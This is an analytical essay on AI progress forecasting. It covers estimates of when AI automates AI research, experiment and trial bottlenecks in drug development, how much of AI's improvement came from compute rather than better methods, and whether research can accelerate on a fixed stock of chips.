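| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
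| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

At least three of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the early dates don't depend on assuming a strong feedback loop. But the methods share much of their evidence, so an error in one source could shift several rows at once. Most rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's ratings of its own work or its employees' impressions. The same arithmetic would put the AI-driven speed-up at only about 1.3 if it used METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

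The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. They revised this to about 75% in July, but put the current speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and slightly more confidence.

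### Would it work without more chips?

During past gains in efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments both grew, so estimates of r may overstate labour's contribution. If labour and experiment compute had grown equally fast and contributed equally, only 0.6 of an apparent r of 1.2 would come from labour. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before, and progress would keep slowing instead of exploding. Some methods may also work only in ever larger training runs.

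Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, responds by considering what the speed-up at Anthropic implies for each link in the loop. He thinks better models add much more research labour than he used to believe, because about two years' worth of progress in ability seems to have produced a very large increase. He has changed his mind less about how far that labour can get without more compute. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, which counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, that progress can speed up only when compute growth does. Under that view, the extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute stops the acceleration only once progress is several times as fast as today.

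He also argues that people who doubt AI's role can't dismiss the evidence. If AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, a given amount of research effort must have become more productive, which would strengthen a different part of the loop. He grants that this may not follow if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly.

That exception matters because METR's published conclusion rules out faster growth in *training* compute, while the objection is mainly about compute for *experiments*. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout the period, so its record can't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing. Davidson himself calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and says the question "could still go either way". He is more confident that automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is now, even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterwards.

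## The view that experiments and trials set the pace

Some people think the time it takes to run experiments and trials limits progress far more than compute or a shortage of ideas, above all in biotechnology. A drug company that finds a better molecule still has to test it in cells, animals and patients, which takes years, whereas an AI company can adopt a better training method in a day.

### The slowest step

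If a share p of a process goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

**1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).**

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program that has to run partly in sequence.

Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, 5 of them before the first human trial, so p is 5/12. Making the early research ten times faster cuts those 5 years to six months and the total to 7.5 years, so development as a whole is only 1.6 times faster. The table shows other cases.

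| Early research (5 years) | Trials and approval (7 years) | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | unchanged | 7.5 years | 1.6 |
| Instant | unchanged | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Unchanged | twice as fast | 8.5 years | 1.4 |
| 10 times as fast | twice as fast | 4 years | 3 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 1.2 years | 10 |

The formula gives the time needed to develop one medicine, not the number of medicines developed each year. A company that finds candidates ten times as fast could test ten times as many at once, if it had the money and enough patients. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never win approval, so a company could also get more medicines approved by choosing better candidates, even if trials took just as long.

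The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a similar argument about whole economies in a 2017 paper on AI and growth. They argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do almost everything else. As one activity gets more productive, it takes up a smaller share of the total, so further gains in it matter less. In the example, early research takes 42% of the time before the tenfold gain and 7% afterwards. Growth is less limited if people can replace some of the slow activity with more of the fast one. For medicine, the question is whether better predictions could replace some of the experiments.

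### Limits outside the computer

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, applies this reasoning to AI in general. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. Before a new method changes much, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, and each of these stages can only go so fast.

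They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve by acting, collecting data and learning from it. AlphaZero needed only hours because its games took place inside a computer. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put more cars on the road only as fast as safety allowed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for such delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

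Medicine has both problems. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already spotted. The example only partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because a careful reviewer, human or AI, might have caught this mistake without a hospital trial.

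Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody has yet. Learning whether a drug or an economic policy works usually requires an experiment on people, and society limits how many it allows. However capable an AI system becomes, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Kapoor and Narayanan think people shouldn't allow. They also doubt that a shortage of new findings is what holds science back.

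Institutions can be as slow as experiments. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much from it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that AI spreads slowly and the idea of strict speed limits. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as use. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, which included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are now two years old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

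What the two wrote about AI research itself has held up less well. They expected its automation to increase gradually, but at Anthropic it rose steeply within months, by the company's own estimate. They have acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Still, their main argument doesn't depend on slow progress in AI methods, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI system. An experiment on a language model runs on chips, and a computer can often check a program or a proof in minutes. AI research therefore depends on the physical world mainly for chips and power, while medicine depends on it at almost every step.

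### Eroom's law

Drug research is a good test of the argument because several of its early steps have already become far faster and cheaper. Over the same decades, its output per dollar fell sharply.

In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and three colleagues named this decline Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. From 1950, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each billion dollars of industry research, after inflation, halved about every nine years. Between 1950 and 2010 that makes

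60 ÷ 9 ≈ 6.7 halvings, or a fall of about 2^6.7 ≈ 100-fold.

Meanwhile, computing and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year.

The slowest-step formula shows why faster chemistry might help very little, but it can't explain why output per dollar fell a hundredfold. Something else must have got worse, and the 2012 paper proposed four causes.

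One cause was that a new drug has to improve on every existing one, including cheap generic versions of old successes. The paper's name for this is the "better than the Beatles" problem, since few people would buy new songs if they had to be better than the Beatles' and the old records were free. The second was that regulators became more cautious, adding requirements after each safety scandal and rarely removing old ones. The third was that companies had grown used to good returns and tended to add staff and money without getting much more for it. Finally, the industry put too much faith in finding drugs by picking a protein that seems to matter in a disease and testing huge numbers of molecules against it. A molecule may affect the protein as intended without helping the patient.

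Scannell has since concentrated on this last problem. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes the predictive validity of screening and disease models as perhaps the main bottleneck in drug research. A disease model here is anything that stands in for a patient, such as a dish of cells or a mouse, and its predictive validity is how well its results match results in people.

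A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company scores N candidates in a model, and the scores have a correlation r with how well the drugs would work in patients. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring candidate will on average be this much better than a typical one:

**expected quality = r × (expected highest of N random draws from a bell curve).**

The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

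| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the chosen drug about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley used a more detailed model and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in screening efficiency. A modest decline in the quality of disease models could therefore cancel out the gains from decades of faster chemistry.

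They also suggested why good models might become scarce. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish often kills them in a patient too, so researchers found many antibiotics, and most bacterial infections became treatable. The diseases that remain hard to treat are disproportionately those with poor models. Many drugs have helped mice with an imitation of Alzheimer's disease and then failed in people.

If Scannell is right, AI that predicts what happens in patients would address the bottleneck directly, whereas using AI only to propose more molecules would repeat the industry's old mistake faster. Scannell points to two 2021 papers by Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who found that raising the success rate in trials would do more for drug research than making it faster or cheaper. But developers need results from patients to train and check a system that makes such predictions, and those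 results come mostly from trials.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that output per dollar had begun to rise. The FDA's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, but research spending grew too, so the gain per dollar was much smaller. Genetic studies have helped companies choose better targets, and companies have moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often accept smaller trials. The count of approvals may overstate the improvement, because a drug for a few thousand people counts as much as one for millions. Even a doubling of output per dollar would undo only one of the nearly seven halvings.

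### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, accepts many of these limits but expects AI to get round them. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

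Amodei's essay borrows an idea from economics. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps only as far as other scarce things allow. Amodei lists five of these: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and consent, and the laws of physics. At first they would severely limit AI. Over time, AI could find ways around some of them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments or helping to improve the clinical trial system.

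He thinks much of the scepticism about AI in biology comes from picturing it as a tool for analysing data, whereas he has in mind a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new techniques. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, happen about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

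His evidence is that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many projects were small and poorly supported, and many discoveries could have come years sooner. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see what it could do.

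The history of CRISPR supports him less than this suggests. Researchers noticed the unusual DNA repeats in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Another group identified an essential component in 2011, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Better scientists might have done those experiments sooner, but they couldn't have skipped them. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment only in late 2023.

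Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration, because some experiments have to follow one another. If a line of research needs ten year-long experiments in sequence, it will take ten years however many AI systems work on it. His forecast depends on his belief that most discoveries are independent enough for AI to pursue hundreds of them at once.

### Could trials become much shorter?

Under the slowest-step formula, a process can go ten times as fast overall only if the part that doesn't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the original time. A medicine that now takes 12 years to develop would have to take 1.2 years, including trials. Amodei assumes something like this, with a delay of about one year from start to finish.

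He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. There is good statistical support for this. In a simple trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of patients needed is roughly

**patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²,**

where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25.

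But even a drug with a strong effect may need a large or long trial. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Some diseases also develop slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's could take many years unless regulators accepted an early measure, such as a blood test, instead of waiting to see who develops the disease. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of this kind may be the most important requirement for extending human life.

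Early signs can be badly misleading. In the late 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would prevent deaths. In a large American trial, patients on two of the drugs then died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. An AI system trained only on heartbeat recordings would probably have recommended the drugs.

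Amodei's main example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took about nine months. He thinks regulators could have approved them in two months. Scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on their vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genome, so faster design could have saved at most two days. The trials went quickly because the virus was spreading fast, so enough volunteers caught it within months, and because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But the episode also shows that much of the usual delay comes from money and rules, which people can change.

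Kapoor and Narayanan object that Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes what a system can do with what people allow it to do. Proving a theorem takes only ability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require permission. Amodei hopes that within a few years AI will help to reform trials, or new jurisdictions will offer less bureaucratic ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think such changes usually take decades. It is too early to test his forecast, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026.

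## How much of AI's improvement came from more compute

AI developers have added compute and improved their methods at the same time, so a chart of results can't show how much each contributed. "Methods" here means everything except the amount of compute, from the design of the network to the choice of training text. To separate the two, researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. If the older method needs three times as much, the newer one has a compute efficiency gain of 3.

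Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, with methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, so compute's share of the growth is log 5 ÷ log 15, or 59%.

### Why the shares depend on scale

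This calculation assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion in larger runs. For example, a new network design might give a 5-fold gain in a small run and a 20-fold gain in a run with 100 times the compute. A developer who goes from the old design in the small run to the new design in the large one multiplies effective compute by 100 × 20, or 2,000. The design gets credit for a 5-fold gain if the developer adopts it before scaling up, but a 20-fold gain if the developer scales up first.

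| Order of the changes | Factor from the design | Factor from compute | Design's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design, then more compute | 5 | 400 | 21% |
| More compute, then new design | 20 | 100 | 39% |

Both divisions are correct. The developer gets the extra factor of four only by making both changes, so it can't be credited to either one alone. The average of the two orders is 30%, but averaging them is a convention.

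Scale-dependence can also make research look more productive than it is. If a developer adopts the new design and then only buys more chips each year, its efficiency advantage over the old design will keep growing. Someone who measures efficiency against the old design will see steady progress in methods, even though nobody has invented anything since the new design.

### Estimates from past models

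*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known early estimate. It fitted a scaling law, in which methods improve at a steady rate, to over 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Compute grew even faster, and the paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement to it, after averaging over the possible orders in which the gains from compute and methods can be counted.

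Epoch AI finds that estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Studies of this kind depend on what developers publish, and developers often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks also rarely stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Many studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption can bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one Epoch AI estimate.

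*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looked for the innovations behind these gains. Ho's work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. Others they found in the literature explained less than another factor of 10, leaving more than 99% of the supposed efficiency gain unexplained.

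The team found much of the gain by training models at several scales. A modern transformer used compute 6.3 times as efficiently as an older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficiently at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When the team extended the trends to the largest runs of 2023, at around 10²³ FLOP, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it came from the switch to transformers, and much of the rest from the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. Most other innovations gave small gains that were about the same at every scale.

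The biggest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, so the result at 10²³ assumes that the trends continue for at least another five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale. Still, the small experiments alone cast doubt on the idea of a steady stream of inventions that each reduce the compute needed to train every model. Progress for small models seems to have been much slower than the earlier estimate implied.

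### Data or model design

Gundlach's team left out improvements in training data. Patel and Han measured these separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of OLMo 2, an open model. The first collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. A later one, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and contains text that a trained filter selected as likely to improve a model.

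Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of model recipes and data collections from different years. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss, because each collection makes some test texts easier to predict than others. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

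Together they give a gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is compatible with Gundlach's result because the comparison starts in 2019, when transformers were already in use, and so leaves out the most valuable design change.

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes a single H100 about eight hours, and the training of GPT-6 Astra took almost a hundred million times as much compute. Patel and Han warn that their split may not hold for such large models. A small model benefits greatly from carefully chosen text because it can learn only a little. A large one can make use of lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which harms the result. Model research also matters more in large runs. Much of it has aimed to keep them from failing, for example when corrections to the parameters grow out of control, or to fit them in the chips'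 memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure the benefit of such research if the 2019 recipe already works at that size.

The compute used to train a model can also leave out the compute used to produce its training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Patel and Han didn't test artificial training data, which the leading companies use widely.

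Epoch AI's own best guess, which covers later stages of training as well as pretraining, is that methods improve about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Improving 10-fold a year would produce a million-fold gain over six years. Much of the difference from Patel and Han's 44-fold gain could come from scale, artificial data and reinforcement learning, or Epoch AI's guess could be too high. The table shows what each estimate implies if training compute grows five-fold a year, as it has for frontier language models since 2020.

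| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9 | 72% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 61% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 41% |
| Epoch AI's range | 2 to 50 | 70% to 29% |

The rows cover different years and different kinds of progress, so their rough agreement on "about half or more" is weaker evidence than it seems. But neither input is negligible in any of them.

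### What reinforcement learning added

A measure of pretraining can miss much of a model's improvement. Lorica compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, and their pretraining losses were nearly equal, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), largely because of reinforcement learning. At 16.6 points a year, one of Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier, that is about 16 months of progress, though OpenAI released the models only 11 months apart.

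It's hard to say whether this gain belongs to compute or methods. OpenAI first needed a way to make reinforcement learning work on reasoning problems, and then needed chips to scale it up. When it released o3, it said it had increased both the compute for this training and the reasoning at the time of use about tenfold. Using the same chips for more pretraining would probably have achieved much less. As in the first table, a large part of the gain required both changes.

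Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to that October. On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. If large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later, that could explain much of the speed-up that METR attributes mostly to AI doing research.

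A larger model could also explain some of the faster growth in Anthropic's scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of those scores to allow for a single jump when the Mythos models, a larger family than Opus, first appeared. Growth after the jump was then 1.63 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times in METR's main analysis. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which makes a jump caused purely by size less likely, but the scores are too few and too noisy to rule it out.

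Open models allow a more systematic comparison because anyone can test their base versions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress outside pretraining loss ran at 52% of the overall pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

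That figure doesn't separate compute from methods. The 52% includes any extra compute developers spent on reinforcement learning and longer answers, while the other 48% includes better pretraining methods and data as well as larger runs. The figure does show that a study confined to pretraining, such as Patel and Han's, covers only about half of recent progress in open models. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' closed models follow the same pattern.

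### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's closed models followed a very different pattern until the end of 2025. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published their pretraining losses partly to persuade AI companies to adopt shared limits based on loss. Cotra and Denain calculated their sevenfold speed-up, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, by fitting two straight lines to 13 base models, excluding an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026.

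METR later estimated the speed-up at between 4 and 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Even a fourfold speed-up would be surprising, since scaling laws predict that improvement slows when compute grows steadily. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, a model that starts 0.30 above the loss floor improves by 0.10 with the first increase and by 0.07 with the second.

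overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" once losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76, the level at which models began to solve long-open mathematical problems, to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one, so it matters a great deal whether the new rate lasts.

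We can't tell from the curve how much extra effective compute produced the fall in loss, because nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Suppose loss on code falls with compute at the rate in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 5 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, 13 times if it is 0.5, and about 40 times if it is 0.6. Any of these increases could come from more chips, better methods or both.

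gw bases the catch-up explanation on public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Large training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up more than once with chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be shown to be better.

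GPT-4.5 is good evidence for this account. OpenAI released it in February 2025, a year before the trend changed, yet its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, according to Mowshowitz. So part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to a loss it had already reached with an unusually large model. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

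A catch-up would use both chips and research, but OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of these models, so outsiders can't tell which contributed more. If this was a catch-up, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare chips. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks pretraining could see many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

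**Measurement problems.** Toby Ord worries that the curve was measured only on OpenAI's own code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they might have become better at predicting it without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's data offer some reassurance, because his main result hardly changed whether he measured the open models' losses on web pages, code or a mixture of other text. But OpenAI may have increased the share of code more than the makers of those models did, and only a test of OpenAI's models on other text could settle this.

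Mowshowitz mentions another possible distortion. GPT-4o splits text into tokens with a newer program than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, and OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. Suppose the old program splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If the new program splits it into 950, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 per token, because each token holds more text. A change like this could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the flat years look flatter. But it happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss began to fall so quickly in 2026.

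The ECI and a similar index from METR show no break in trend at that time, though one might expect them to if OpenAI's models had begun improving several times as fast. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason in a research note of 5 December, Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long written reasoning, and gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so they capture this skill, which pretraining loss does not.

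On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved through better reasoning until late 2025 and through better pretraining afterwards, while overall ability rose at a fairly steady pace. This fits the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 well. If it's right, a sevenfold speed-up in loss is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress as a whole. The METR note offers the hypothesis only as a possible explanation, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. It's also possible that the indexes respond slowly, or that their benchmarks don't measure what better pretraining adds.

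### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, covering Claude 1 through its latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because the companies use different test data and units. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had stayed fairly flat.

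This supports gw's explanation. If an industry-wide advance had made pretraining improve seven times as fast, Anthropic's curve would probably bend more sharply. A company that had never fallen behind would have less catching up to do. Anthropic's smaller speed-up still needs explaining, and better methods are a plausible explanation if its training compute kept growing at the old rate.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a lot but barely changed loss. The same pattern has now appeared at two companies and in Ivanov's open models. Pretraining loss is a useful measure of one stage of training, but using it to estimate how much of AI's overall progress came from compute would leave out reinforcement learning, one of the most important recent sources of improvement.

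### Data that would settle the division

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the models of 2026 lay on the same curve as GPT-4 in that chart, compute would explain the fall in loss, but if they lay well below it, methods would explain much of the fall.

Training models with new recipes on old compute budgets would give a more direct answer. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could now perform in around ten days at 35% utilisation. The AI company Magic has done something close to this. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost about $500,000. A model Magic trained with ten times as much compute did better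 on tests of loss than every publicly available open base model.

Magic's result suggests that better methods can save a great deal of compute even at 2020 budgets. It also shows that two developers' methods can differ widely in the same year, which is a serious problem for studies that assume all developers' methods are equally good. But it compares one new recipe with other recent ones. Measuring six years of progress would require training the GPT-3 recipe and a current recipe at the same budgets, from perhaps 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the current recipe were 50 times as compute-efficient at every budget, researchers could credit methods with a factor of 50. If its advantage rose from 50-fold at the smallest budget to 5,000-fold at the largest, most of the improvement would depend on the combination of compute and methods.

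Such a test would also need to swap the data and the model recipes separately, as Patel and Han did, and count the compute used to produce any artificial data. For reinforcement learning, researchers would need to know how much compute each model used after pretraining, but companies publish very little about this. To compare companies' losses, researchers would need to measure loss on a shared set of unseen texts, per character instead of per token.

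Training a model with the old recipe at a large budget would be the hardest part to fund, since a company would have to spend millions of dollars on a model it already knew would be poor. Competitors would also learn from the published results which changes had helped most. Pachocki acknowledges that even OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

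## Can AI research speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

If a company stopped buying chips, it could still run more AI researchers, because better software lets the same hardware run more copies of a model. But the chips can perform only a limited number of operations a year, and the researchers' experiments would have to share those operations. Whether research could keep accelerating depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

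### Why ideas need compute

Researchers can't be sure a new training method works until they train a model with it. Suppose a company has 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments. That is enough for 100,000 runs of 10²² FLOP or 100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. With ten times as many researchers, the company might have ten times as many ideas, but it could still do only the same number of runs.

Small runs use little compute, but their results can mislead researchers about what works at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering training text helps when compute is scarce and hurts when there is enough of it. Small runs can also make a useful method look unpromising. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network. Forethought cites one estimate that this design is 7 times as compute-efficient as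 a dense model at 10²² FLOP and another that puts the gain at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with scale, so a team that tried the design only in tiny runs might have dropped it.

Researchers can save compute by working more carefully. They can pick experiments that are likely to be informative, stop failing runs early, and rewrite code so that each run finishes sooner. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

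### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

**Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour by people and AI, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. It is usually converted into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

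Set today's compute, labour and output to 1, let a be 0.5, and raise labour tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8.

Even unlimited labour would only double output, since 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3,

with no upper limit.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit |
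|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

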